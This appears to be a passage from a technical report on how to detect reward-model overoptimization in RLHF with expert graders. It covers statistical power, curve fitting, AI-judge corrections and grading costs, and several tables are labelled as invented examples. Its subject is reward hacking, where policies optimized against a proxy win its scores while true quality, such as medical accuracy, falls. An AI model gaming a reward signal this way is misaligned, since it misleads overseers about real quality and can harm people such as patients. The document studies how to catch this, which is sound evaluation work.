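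Repeated items reveal unreliable grading. If a doctor sees the same pair a week later with the sides swapped and changes their verdict, they are either inconsistent or tend to favour one side. Having several doctors grade the same pairs shows how often they agree. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10–20% of each labeller's questions from a shared pool to measure this agreement. In most batches, they also included comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. The win rate in these comparisons stayed roughly constant over the months, so there was no sign that the labellers' standards were drifting.

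### Reading the result

The table gives four invented results for the medical experiment. All figures are win rates against the baseline, and the reward model's predictions are the same in each case.

| | n = 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's prediction | 50% | 67% | 77% | 84% | 88% | 91% |
| Doctors' grade rises | 50% | 56% | 60% | 64% | 67% | 69% |
| Doctors' grade levels off | 50% | 58% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 61% |
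| Doctors' grade falls | 50% | 63% | 60% | 55% | 49% | 43% |
| Overall grade rises… | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| …while medical accuracy falls | 50% | 49% | 47% | 44% | 40% | 36% |

If the doctors' grade rises throughout, selecting more heavily with the reward model still improves answers up to n = 1,024, although the model overstates the gain. At n = 16, it predicts a 27-point advantage over chance, but the doctors' grades show an advantage of only 10 points. Regressional Goodhart alone can produce such a shortfall.

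If the grade levels off, the reward model has stopped distinguishing answers that differ in ways doctors care about, and sampling more than 16 answers wastes computing power but does no visible harm. If the grade falls, the best setting is near n = 4, and the planned deployment already samples more answers than that. Telling a shallow fall from a plateau takes many more grades than showing that best-of-16 beats the baseline.

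In the last case the overall grade hides a problem, perhaps because the selected answers are clearer and more complete but contain more mistakes. Graders do make such trades. Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries of a post about wedding planning. Four labellers chose the one with a false statement about the author's feelings, and three chose the one that was accurate but missed the main point. Preferring the inaccurate summary may be reasonable for a Reddit post, but a hospital might reject any policy whose medical accuracy falls. The team should decide before grading begins which criteria must not get worse, even if the overall grade improves, since afterwards it will be tempted to choose whichever interpretation favours deployment.

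A single before-and-after comparison can't separate these cases. At n = 16 the doctors' overall win rate is 60% in all four, so a team that tested only its planned setting would conclude each time that optimization had worked. Testing only a heavily optimized policy is no better. In the third case, the win rate rose by 13 points and then fell back to 49% at n = 256, so a team that tested only at n = 256 would conclude that the reward model had no effect.

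### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Best-of-n is easier to run than reinforcement learning, but results from grading its outputs may not apply to a policy trained with reinforcement learning at the same KL. KL is an average, and very different changes can have the same average.

Best-of-16 has a KL of 1.84 nats from the starting policy and makes any output at most 16 times as probable as it was under that policy. A trained policy can have the same average KL if it matches the starting policy on nine prompts out of ten and, on the tenth, always writes one answer that originally had a probability of one in 100 million. Its KL is log(100 million), or 18.4 nats, on that prompt and zero on the others. Doctors grading best-of-16 outputs would almost certainly never see that answer.

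Reinforcement learning also increases KL faster than best-of-n, so a best-of-n curve can suggest a decline too early. The two methods looked more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, but reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score. A poor best-of-n result is a good reason to distrust a reward model, but a team that intends to deploy a trained policy needs experts to grade that policy's checkpoints.

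### Why accuracy on fixed pairs is not enough

As a shortcut, the team could have doctors label a fixed set of answer pairs once, then check how often the reward model agrees with them. Developers routinely evaluate reward models this way, using public benchmarks.

High accuracy doesn't rule out overoptimization, because accuracy weights all pairs equally, whereas optimization favors the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly except for one dangerous kind, which makes up 1% of the policy's output and always gets the top score. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer, so the model's accuracy is about 98%. Yet best-of-16 returns a dangerous answer 15% of the time, and best-of-256 does so 92% of the time.

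Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on the same data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold standard and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 combinations, they measured the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs. They then optimized against the proxy and divided the resulting gain in gold score by the gain from optimizing against the gold model directly. The rank correlation between accuracy and this ratio was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is informative, but proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different gains.

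If independent, normally distributed noise were a proxy's only fault, accuracy would be enough. It would determine *s*, the share of the proxy's apparent gain that is real, through

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√*s*)/π,

so that 75% accuracy would mean that half of the gain is real. Wen and colleagues solved this relationship numerically and found combinations that departed from it. With one gold model, scores hardly fell as n increased. With another, they fell for nearly every proxy, including some of similar accuracy.

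The proxy's accuracy also changes as the policy is trained. Dai and colleagues sorted the responses from three PPO runs by whether they contained any token that was very improbable given the reward model's training data. The proxy agreed with a synthetic gold model on 72–76% of comparisons involving ordinary responses and on 58–62% of those involving unusual ones. Unusual responses became more common as training went on, so accuracy on a fixed test set became less representative of accuracy on the policy's current responses.

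In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested 14 reward models on mathematics problems, using correct answers as the gold standard. They measured overoptimization as the area between the proxy and gold curves up to n = 1,024, divided by the area under the gold curve.

RewardBench's mathematics section pairs human-written solutions with wrong answers from a version of GPT-4. Accuracy on these pairs explained at most 3% of the variation in this measure. One reason may be that the human solutions were shorter, averaging 219 tokens against 407 for step-by-step solutions written by a model. Results from comparing three correct and three incorrect answers per problem, drawn from many different models, explained 84–94% of the variation.

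That is encouraging for anyone choosing among reward models, and doctors could label a similar medical benchmark. But Kim and colleagues also found that the benchmark designs that best tracked overoptimization were not the best at predicting performance after PPO. Their measure is also limited because the area between the curves can be large when the gold score rises slowly as well as when it falls. The medical team could use such a benchmark to judge which of several reward models is likely to resist overoptimization best, but not to find out whether doctors' grades for the chosen one start to fall at n = 4 or n = 400.

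## How few expert judgments can trace the curve?

A few hundred expert judgments can trace the curve if it bends sharply and has the shape that Gao and colleagues found with a synthetic gold model. Each of their formulas has only two unknown numbers, α and β. Dividing both sides by *d* shows why this helps:

- best-of-n: R/*d* = α − β*d*
- reinforcement learning: R/*d* = α − β log *d*

Gold reward divided by *d* is a straight line when plotted against *d* for best-of-n sampling, or against log *d* for reinforcement learning. Two points determine a line, so accurate expert grades at two levels of optimization are enough to calculate α and β, and therefore the rest of the curve. With grades at a third level, we can check whether the points actually lie on a line.

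We assume that expert grades follow these formulas. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar results when they switched to WebGPT's question-answering task, but a reward model supplied the gold scores in all their experiments.

If the formulas hold, setting the slope to zero gives the peak positions stated earlier. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2β*d*, so the peak is at *d* = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log *d* − β, so the peak is at *d* = exp(α/β − 1), where the gold score is β*d*. Quality under reinforcement learning returns to its starting value at *e* (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

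Small errors in β move the predicted peak a long way. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, a reinforcement-learning policy peaks at a KL of about 20 nats. If β is really 0.36, the peak is at 35 nats. Best-of-n has the same problem because n grows exponentially with KL. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.225 moves the peak from n = 147 to n = 378.

### How much a win rate reveals

To plan an experiment, one has to translate gold scores into win rates. The gold scores of Gao and colleagues are in standard deviations, so their values of α and β don't convert directly. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used the more convenient Bradley–Terry scale, on which R is the log-odds of the win rate W against the baseline:

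R = log( W / (1 − W) ).

The standard error of a win rate W from N independent comparisons is √(W(1 − W)/N), so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. Near 50%, a 95% interval extends about 10 percentage points either way at 100 comparisons, 5 points at 400 and 2.5 points at 1,600.

One win rate, however accurate, can't locate a peak. Nakano and colleagues report that people preferred best-of-64 answers from their largest model to single answers from the same model 68% of the time, a log-odds of 0.75 at *d* = 1.78. A curve with α = 0.42 and β = 0, which rises forever, fits this result as well as one with α = 1 and β = 0.32, which peaks near n = 28. If the second curve is right, best-of-64 is already past the peak.

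### A shallow fall and a steep one

Two invented best-of-n curves both have α = 1, but the shallow one has β = 0.25 and the steep one has β = 0.4. At n = 64 they give win rates of 73% and 63% respectively. WebGPT's 68% falls between them, so win rates of this size are realistic, at least at that n.

Suppose a team wants to show that quality falls between the peak and n = 1,024. It shows experts the two selected answers side by side. If the peak setting truly wins a share *w* of these comparisons, the number needed is roughly

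N = 2 / (*w* − ½)².

This gives the team an 80% chance (a "power" of 80%) of a result that is significant at the usual 5% level.

| | Shallow curve (β = 0.25) | Steep curve (β = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | *d* = 2, n ≈ 147 | *d* = 1.25, n ≈ 12 |
| Win rate against baseline at the peak | 73.1% | 65.1% |
| Win rate against baseline at n = 1,024 | 72.2% | 51.6% |
| Peak setting against n = 1,024, head to head | 51.2% | 63.7% |
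| Head-to-head comparisons needed | about 14,000 | about 105 |
| Comparisons needed if each level meets only the baseline | about 70,000 | about 400 |

Detecting the steep fall takes few comparisons, but detecting the shallow one would take 14,000, and Nakano and colleagues collected only about 21,500 in their whole project. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the team already knows where the peak is.

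The last two rows of the table also show the drawback of a common baseline. The difference between two separately measured win rates includes the error from both. A team that mainly wants to know whether n = 1,024 is worse than n = 16 should have experts compare them directly, and use the baseline for drawing the curve.

The difference between the two curves comes from the geometry of a parabola. At a distance *d* from the start, the gold score lies below its peak by exactly

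β(*d* − *d*\*)²,

where *d*\* is the position of the peak. The required number of comparisons grows with the inverse square of this gap, and hence roughly with the inverse fourth power of the distance from the peak. Testing a level half as far from the peak takes about sixteen times as many comparisons.

Detecting a shortfall against the proxy's prediction also takes few comparisons. In the medical example of the previous section, the reward model predicted a 77% win rate at n = 16, but the doctors' grades gave 60%. About 70 comparisons would usually be enough to reject the prediction if the team had calibrated the reward model well.

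The peak is harder to locate on the shallow curve than on the steep one. Suppose the team spends 1,000 comparisons against the baseline, half at n = 11 and half at n = 1,024, and fits α and β. A typical 95% interval for the peak runs from n = 10 to n = 17 on the steep curve, and from about n = 40 to beyond n = 100,000 on the shallow curve.

Much of the precision on the steep curve comes from the formula. Without it, the team would have to show directly that best-of-12 beats settings on both sides, which takes about 4,700 comparisons against best-of-4 and 2,500 against best-of-64.

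When settings are hard to tell apart, the choice between them also matters least for overall quality. On the shallow curve, a team that mistakenly chose n = 378 instead of n = 147 would waste computing power but lose only about a quarter of a percentage point in win rate, which users would hardly notice. However, a one-point loss on a single criterion such as medical accuracy may matter a great deal, and it is no easier to detect.

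### Where to place the levels

Grades at the starting point, n = 1, don't help estimate α or β, because both formulas fix R at zero there, but some are still useful as a control. The most informative level is the farthest one the team can reach, since the term with β grows with the square of *d*. The best second level is at 40–50% of that distance, and it should get at least half of the grades. If the farthest level is n = 1,024, the second is at an n of about 6 to 11. A third level belongs between them, ideally at the setting that the team plans to deploy.

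Measuring at a larger n takes less expert time but more computing. On the shallow curve, the gold score at n = 60,000 is so far below the peak that about 280 head-to-head comparisons would be enough to detect the fall, compared with 14,000 at n = 1,024. Those 280 comparisons would require some 17 million sampled answers, which is large but not unreasonable, since Coste and colleagues generated and scored 12.5 million for their synthetic experiment. However, the result would apply directly only to n = 60,000, and extending it to settings that anyone would use would rely entirely on the formula.

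For reinforcement learning, the levels should be evenly spaced in log *d*. Very early checkpoints add little to the fit because the formula probably fails near the origin. Checkpoints from one run describe only that run. Another run with a different random seed may peak elsewhere, and more grading of the first run's checkpoints can't show this.

Widely spaced levels can miss part of the curve if it has an unexpected shape. Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem that true reward turns at most once for any bounded true reward, which is too general. Suppose that experts approve of outputs between the 60th and 80th percentiles of the proxy's ranking and of those in the top 0.1%, and reject all others. The share of approved outputs is then 20% at n = 1, 30% at n = 3, 3% at n = 20 and 63% at n = 1,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem holds if quality turns at most once from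 the bottom of the proxy's ranking to the top, but nobody can know that before grading. A team that graded only n = 3 and n = 1,000 would miss the trough, so a few cheap comparisons at intermediate levels are a sensible precaution.

Every level should use the same prompts. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) measured the benefit on six sets of human-scored machine translations from the annual WMT evaluations. When two translation systems received different source texts instead of the same ones, the variance of the estimated difference between them rose by 128–181% on average in the three sets from 2022, and by 16–56% in the three later ones. At the largest of these increases, a team that changed prompts between levels would need nearly three times as many grades for the same precision.

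*Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) describes a platform for evaluating translations that can assign more of the grading to the leading systems while a study is running, which finds the best system sooner. This suits a team that only wants to choose a setting. It would be a mistake for tracing overoptimization, because it collects too few grades at the heavily optimized levels whose decline the team wants to measure.

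A team can also grade in stages, starting with 100 comparisons between a low and a high level and continuing only if the result is unclear. It has to fix the stopping rule in advance, because testing at the 5% level after each of five equal batches and stopping at the first significant result produces a false alarm about 14% of the time. Pearmut shows results only on request, which Zouhar and Kocmi say is meant to prevent decisions mid-study.

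### More prompts or more graders?

Given 600 comparisons, a team could have one expert grade each of 600 prompts or three experts grade each of 200. Using 600 prompts is usually better because prompts differ in how much selection helps, and a second opinion on the same prompt adds no information about that variation.

Suppose that the overall win rate is 60%, and that the share of experts who would prefer the optimized answer varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 30 points. The variance of a single verdict is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Of this, 0.09 comes from differences between prompts and 0.15 from disagreement among experts about the same prompt. With *m* prompts and *k* experts per prompt, the variance of the estimated win rate is

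0.09/*m* + 0.15/(*mk*).

With 600 prompts and one expert per prompt, the 95% interval is 3.9 points either way. With 200 prompts and three experts per prompt, it is 5.2 points either way, the same as with about 340 comparisons on separate prompts.

Multiple graders are still useful on a subset of the data for measuring how often experts agree. They also make sense when prompts are scarce, as with rare diseases, or when the team needs a reliable verdict on each case.

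The number of experts matters as well, because the calculations above assume independent comparisons, and 14,000 verdicts from four doctors are not independent. If doctors' average verdicts vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, a panel of four adds a standard error of 2.5 points, which adding prompts does not reduce. The margin of error at 400 comparisons then rises from the usual 5 points to about 7.

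### Nested samples

The nested samples proposed in the previous section require fewer grades because the same answer is often the best at more than one level. The best of the first 64 answers is equally likely to be in any position, so a quarter of the time it is among the first 16 and is also the best of those.

The best answer so far often stays the same as the sample grows, so experts can grade fewer answers than there are points on the curve. With six levels from n = 1 to n = 1,024, each four times the last, they grade an average of 4.75 different answers per question instead of 6. Doubling n at each level gives eleven levels but raises the average only to 6. A curve with a point at every n from 1 to 1,024 takes only about 7.5 graded answers per question, or about 1,500 comparisons with the baseline for 200 questions.

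The resulting curve looks more precise than it is, because neighbouring points share most of their answers and so most of their errors. The whole curve can sit several points too high or too low, and the 1,023 points after the start are not independent tests of the formula.

Sharing also helps in head-to-head comparisons. Best-of-147 and best-of-1,024 return the same answer to about 14% of questions, so those questions count as ties and need no grading. On the shallow curve, this reduces the 14,000 comparisons to about 10,000.

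### Why the WebGPT estimator demands so many grades

Synthetic experiments get more out of a pool of answers with the weighted average mentioned earlier, which Nakano and colleagues derived for WebGPT. In a pool of four answers there are six possible pairs. The answer that the proxy ranks highest wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one and the lowest wins none. The expected gold score of best-of-2 is therefore 3/6 of the top answer's gold score, plus 2/6 of the next, plus 1/6 of the third. In general, with N answers in the pool, the one ranked *i*-th from the bottom gets the weight

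C(*i* − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The numerator counts the samples of size n in which that answer comes top, since the other n − 1 must all rank below it. The estimator is unbiased because it averages over every possible sample of size n instead of relying on one.

However, this estimator requires a gold score for every answer ranked n-th or higher from the bottom. With 64 answers in the pool and n = 16, that is 49 answers per question. Covering every n from 1 to 64 requires grading all 64, or 12,800 grades for 200 questions. Nested samples cover the same range with about 4.7 grades per question. Nakano and colleagues call it wasteful to draw n fresh answers for each estimate, which is true when a reward model does the grading, but when experts do it, the grades are the main expense. The additional grades also cover the same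 200 questions, so they reduce the error no more efficiently than additional graders would.

WebGPT's gold scores for the curve came from a second reward model trained on a separate part of the human data. This model predicted human preference well up to n = 64, but Nakano and colleagues expected it to be too optimistic at sufficiently large n, where it would also be overoptimized.

HedgeTune, a procedure from Khalaf and colleagues, appears to need even less, since it finds the best n from one set of outputs from the starting policy, each with a proxy score and a true score. It works well with a judge that can score thousands of outputs, but with experts it becomes unreliable at large n, where overoptimization is most likely. An output at percentile *u* of the proxy's ranking gets the weight n*u*ⁿ⁻¹, the best-of-n density from earlier, and most outputs in a random set rank too low to get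 a weight much above zero. If experts grade 1,000 random outputs, the effective sample size is about 120 at n = 16, 31 at n = 64 and 2 at n = 1,024.

### Letting an AI judge do part of the work

Prediction-powered estimation combines a few expert grades with many from an AI judge. The judge grades every prompt, and the experts grade a random subset. The team then corrects the judge's average by the average difference between the expert and judge grades on that subset.

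For example, suppose the judge estimates a win rate of 80% on 2,000 prompts. On another 200 prompts that experts also graded, the judge's estimate is 79% and the experts' is 62%. The judge overestimates the win rate by 17 points there, so the corrected estimate is 80 − 17 = 63%.

A weight λ controls how far the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = λ × (judge's mean on the other prompts) + mean of (expert − λ × judge) on the expert-graded prompts.

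With λ = 0 the estimate doesn't use the judge, and λ = 1 gives the example above. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased, no matter how bad the judge is, because the judge's errors are added once and subtracted once, so they cancel on average. The best λ is the covariance of the expert's and the judge's verdicts divided by the variance of the judge's verdicts, reduced slightly when there are few other prompts.

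The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between expert and judge verdicts across prompts. If the judge grades far more prompts than the experts do, it reduces the number of expert grades needed for the same precision by a fraction of about ρ², which is 16% at a correlation of 0.4 and 49% at 0.7. The judge's verdicts must help predict on which prompts the experts find the optimized answer better, so a judge that is right only on average provides no reduction. A judge whose verdicts were consistently opposite to the experts' would still reduce the number of expert grades needed, with a negative λ.

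Gao, Sicilia and Shi applied the method to comparisons between translation systems, with automatic translation metrics as the judge. Averaged over pairs of systems, the best metric saved 15.5% of human scores for English–German, 13.5% for English–Russian, 9.3% for Chinese–English, 18.6% for English–Chinese and 10.1% for Japanese–English. BLEU, an old metric that counts overlapping words and phrases, saved 1.3% for English–German. These savings are theoretical values calculated from correlations, but the team also resampled the data to find how many human scores each test needed. The metrics with the highest calculated savings also saved the most scores in that check.

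These gains are modest. A saving of 18.6% reduces the 14,000 comparisons for the shallow curve to 11,400, and the 105 for the steep curve to 85. A better judge would save more, but the experts' own disagreement limits how much. In the earlier example, where differences between prompts accounted for 0.09 of the variance of 0.24, even a judge that knew the exact share of experts preferring each answer would save at most 0.09/0.24, or 37.5%, because the rest of the variance depends on which expert happens to be grading, and no judge can predict that.

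But the correction is essential. In the same study, 95% intervals based only on scores from GEMBA, a metric built on a language model, were very narrow and contained the true difference about 30% of the time. With the correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

With very small expert samples, the standard test understates the uncertainty because the team has to estimate λ and the error of the result from the same few grades. In simulations with 20 human-scored items and no real difference between systems, Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that the test's false positive rate was as high as 12.3% instead of 5%. For such small samples, they recommend a permutation test, which compares the observed result with those obtained by randomly swapping the two systems' labels on each item.

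### Why each level needs its own correction

A correction estimated only at a low n is unreliable for the judge's verdicts at other values of n, because it measures the gap between the judge and the experts, and optimization can widen that gap. The table shows an invented case in which the judge shares some of the proxy's errors.

| | n = 4 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, other prompts | 66% | 78% | 85% |
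| Judge, expert-graded prompts | 65% | 79% | 86% |
| Experts, same prompts | 60% | 62% | 49% |
| Estimate with the correction from each level | 61% | 61% | 48% |
| Estimate with the correction from n = 4 | 61% | 73% | 80% |

The team sees a plateau and then a collapse when it computes a separate correction at each level, but steady improvement when it uses the correction from n = 4 throughout. The estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only when experts grade a random sample of the outputs under study, and best-of-4 answers are not a random sample of best-of-1,024 answers.

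In WebGPT, a judge's reliability depended on the kind of optimization. Nakano and colleagues describe their second reward model as a good predictor of human preference as long as the policy had not been trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model. A correction estimated on best-of-n answers would therefore have been unsafe to apply to their reinforcement-learning policies.

The team also needs to re-estimate the weight λ. Optimized answers tend to be close in quality and hard to rank, so the correlation between judge and experts may well fall as n rises. The judge would then save the fewest expert grades at high n, where the team most needs the savings. The translation figures come from systems that differ in many ways, so the savings could be smaller when comparing neighbouring levels of one policy.

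## What does expert grading cost?

The wage bill for an expert-graded curve is a product of five numbers:

cost = levels of optimization × prompts × graders per prompt × hours per judgment × hourly pay.

The medical experiment has 200 questions at each of six levels, with one doctor per question, so it needs 1,200 judgments. If doctors earn $100 an hour, the judgments cost $4,000 at two minutes each and $60,000 at half an hour each. Physicians have worked at both speeds in published studies, so a team should time a few judgments before setting a budget.

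A small study can be cheap. *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025) tested a reward model for writing quality with nine professional writers. Each writer ranked three versions of a passage: a first draft, a randomly chosen edit, and the edit that the reward model scored highest out of 20. Three writers ranked each of 100 sets at $100 per ten rankings, so the 300 rankings cost $3,000. Each ranking covered two levels of optimization (roughly best-of-n with n = 1 and n = 20), which is cheaper than grading them separately.

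Longer outputs take experts far more time to grade. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans and recruited 25 machine learning experts to compare its plans with the starting model's. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 research goals and had 45 minutes per judgment, for a total of 225 hours for one checkpoint. Grading six checkpoints this way would take 1,350 hours and raise each expert's share from 9 hours to 54.

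### Minutes and pay

Several studies give the time or pay for one judgment. In *MedSonor* (2026), six physicians compared answers from AI systems that process clinical audio. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) had 149 US physicians compare written answers on five scales, including accuracy and completeness. In *ProMedical* (2026), ten physicians compared pairs of answers and checked each pair against a detailed rubric. *Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) had professional linguists mark errors in English–Russian translations. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI on professional work, had experts from 44 occupations compare finished products such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks.

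| Study | One item | Time | Pay per item | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MedSonor* | Two answers | 45 seconds | about $1.20 | about $95 |
| Feng and colleagues | Two answers, five scales | 127 seconds (median) | – | – |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | Three passages, ranked | – | $10 | – |
| Popov and colleagues | One translated segment | 21 minutes | $4.89 | $14 |
| *ProMedical* | Two answers and a rubric | 30 minutes | $4 | $8 |
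| Goel and colleagues | Two research plans | 45 minutes (allotted) | – | – |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Two work products | 109 minutes | $86 | $47 |

The physicians' times differ by a factor of 40, partly because the studies gave them different tasks. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers took less than half as long to choose the better of two legal documents as to score the same kinds of documents against a rubric. Pairwise comparison therefore takes less expert time when tracing a curve. It can still cover several criteria, since Feng and colleagues' physicians typically rated all five in about two minutes. It is less clear whether two minutes is enough to notice a wrong dose.

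Hourly pay varies even more, mostly by country. Two law graduates in China earned $15 an hour for reviewing legal consultations in *LexPilot* (2026), and legal experts in South Korea earned about $30 in *KoBLEX* (2025). *JudgmentBench* values American lawyers' time at $125 an hour when a data company supplied them and $1,000 when law firms did, although much of that time was donated. A team can't just hire where pay is lowest, because a lawyer trained in Chinese civil law isn't an expert on an American merger agreement.

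Experts also take longer. Popov and colleagues compared their linguists with "assessors", native Russian speakers who had advanced English but no training in translation. One pass over 10,000 segments would cost about $48,900 with linguists and about $6,500 with assessors. The linguists earned about 3.5 times as much per hour and took 2.2 times as long, which made them about 7.5 times as expensive. The pay gap was smaller in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), where expert graders earned double the hourly wage of the other annotators.

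The linguists took longer than the assessors but graded somewhat better. When Popov and colleagues checked graders against two reference experts, a third expert found 47% of the errors and the assessors found 39%. Annotators from the regular WMT evaluation found 12%, though they followed a simpler procedure. For a team with a fixed budget, buying seven assessor judgments instead of one expert judgment would reduce random error, but it wouldn't remove mistakes that all the assessors share, which are the main reason for hiring experts.

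For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons per task for each model on 220 tasks, or 1,980 comparisons per model. At $86 per comparison, one point on a curve would cost about $170,000, and a curve with six points would cost about $1 million. With one comparison per task, each point would cost about $19,000. The 109 minutes are for an expert's first look at a task, so repeat comparisons should go faster. But the $86 assumes median wages for each occupation, which Patwardhan and colleagues say probably understates the market price of experts who averaged 14 years of experience.

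### Costs beyond wages

Recruiting the experts is a lot of work in itself. Feng and colleagues relied on OpenEvidence, a company that makes a clinical AI tool, to email 12,000 doctors. Only 214 responded and 149 finished, about one for every 80 emails. A team without such a partner would have had to find another way to reach thousands of doctors. Matching doctors to questions in their own specialty made this harder. The survey drew on 3,600 questions from 36 specialties, but physicians rated only 620 questions from 30 specialties. OpenEvidence's product was also one of the four systems tested, though the physicians didn't know which system had written which answer.

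Candidates then have to qualify. GDPval's experts needed at least four years in their occupation and had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. In *ProfBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks with expert-written criteria, annotators took a test before joining, and reviewers approved their work at every stage. The annotators often earned more per hour than full-time jobs in their fields pay. Popov and colleagues note that a translation team must repeat much of its recruiting, training and calibration for every new pair of languages.

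These fixed costs make a small panel that does a lot of grading cheaper than a large one. But a large panel has an advantage because, as the previous section explained, the habits of four doctors can bias a whole curve.

Much of the money spent on experts goes into writing test questions and grading criteria rather than grading outputs. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that OpenAI developed HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, with 262 physicians from 60 countries. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI reduced 15,079 conversations with clinicians to 525 test cases for HealthBench's successor, HealthBench Professional. In *LexRubric* (2026), reference answers and criteria for 872 legal questions cost about $154,000, or $177 per question.

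Rubrics are appealing because experts write the criteria once and an AI judge can then apply them to any number of checkpoints. Physicians received about 860,000 yen (roughly $5,500) to write and review 80 cases for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench. One of its AI judges then made 30,780 judgments for $29. Expert grading costs more with each new checkpoint, because an expert has to read the new outputs.

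Budgets also limit what researchers study. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), which used professional translators, covers only news texts "for budget reasons". Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from the 2025 conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics and found that 55 reported no human evaluation. They blame the difficulty of setting one up as well as the expense.

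### Delay

Expert grades usually arrive too late to guide a training run. The 2025 WMT evaluation took two months with 158 annotators. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months writing and validating criteria. They averaged 46 hours each, little more than a full-time week, but worked only about two hours a week.

A larger panel shortens the grading itself. Feng and colleagues' 149 physicians made about eight comparisons each, roughly 15 minutes of work at the median time. But OpenEvidence spent six days just emailing the invitations, whereas an AI judge can grade a checkpoint while training continues. In the *Rubric Dropout* experiment, the gold judge graded the policy every 20 steps, and a team could have used those grades to stop near the peak. If a training run takes a week and experts take a month to grade step 100, their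 grades arrive too late to affect the run. Pausing it to wait for them would leave expensive hardware idle.

If grading is delayed, the team can still trace the curve by having experts grade saved checkpoints after the run ends, and it can release an earlier checkpoint if the later ones turn out worse. But the team loses the chance to repair the proxy partway through. A slow evaluation may also describe a model that people no longer use. Feng and colleagues cite the cost of collecting new ratings each time the systems change as a barrier to keeping their comparison current.

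### What a single final checkpoint hides

Expert grading is expensive and slow, so teams tend to run one expert study at the end of a project. Goel and colleagues say this is why they ran theirs only once. During development they relied on a stronger AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4. The proxy was a frozen copy of the starting model. Its score rose throughout training, but the stronger judge's score began to diverge from it after about step 120. They selected the step 100 checkpoint, and the experts compared only that checkpoint with the starting model.

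The experts preferred the trained model's plans, but they saw only the checkpoint the AI judge had picked, at step 100. Their grades therefore can't show whether that was a good place to stop. Their preference might have peaked at step 40 or kept rising to step 200. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that developers of the most advanced models would also need experts for intermediate decisions like this one, because no stronger model exists to act as the judge.

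With one expert per goal instead of three, the same 225 hours would have covered three checkpoints, enough for a partial curve. Under the previous section's assumptions about how much prompts and experts vary, the 95% interval for each win rate would have widened from about 7 points either way to 10. That loss of precision is reasonable for two more points on the curve, though the team would also have lost the information on how often experts agree. Alternatively, the team could have kept three experts per goal and also compared step 100 directly with a much later checkpoint. Detecting a decline as steep as the one in the previous section would take about 105 comparisons, or 79 hours at 45 minutes each.

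### What $10,000 buys

Suppose a team has $10,000 and sets aside $2,000 for recruiting and training. It could spend the remaining $8,000 on having physicians compare answers to clinical questions or on having professionals compare work products. The physicians take Feng and colleagues' median time per comparison and are paid $100 an hour, the rate at which *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* values clinicians' time. The professionals' time and cost per comparison match GDPval's averages.

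| | Clinical answers | Professional work products |
|---|---|---|
| Wages per comparison | $3.53 | $86 |
| Comparisons for $8,000 | about 2,270 | 93 |
| 95% interval per level, with four levels | ±4 points | ±20 points |
| Smallest head-to-head win rate that $8,000 can reliably detect | 53% | 65% |
| Wages to detect the steep fall (105 comparisons) | $370 | $9,000 |
| Wages to detect the shallow fall (14,000 comparisons) | $49,000 | $1.2 million |

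"Reliably" again means with 80% power. Each of the physicians' comparisons costs a twenty-fourth as much as one by GDPval's experts. The physicians earn about twice as much per hour, but a comparison takes them two minutes instead of almost two hours.

The team with clinical questions can draw a useful curve. It could use the $2,000 to train 20 doctors for an hour each, and each would then grade for about four hours. The estimate of 2,270 comparisons is probably too high, because a few long judgments can pull the average time well above the median. Popov and colleagues based their estimates on total hours worked for this reason. If the average were twice the median, the interval at each of four levels would still be about ±6 points.

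The team with work products shouldn't attempt a curve. It would have only 23 comparisons at each of four levels, so a measured win rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% to 80%. It would learn more by spending the whole $8,000 on comparing the checkpoint it plans to release with a much more heavily optimized one. Even then, it would have slightly less than an 80% chance of detecting the steep fall.

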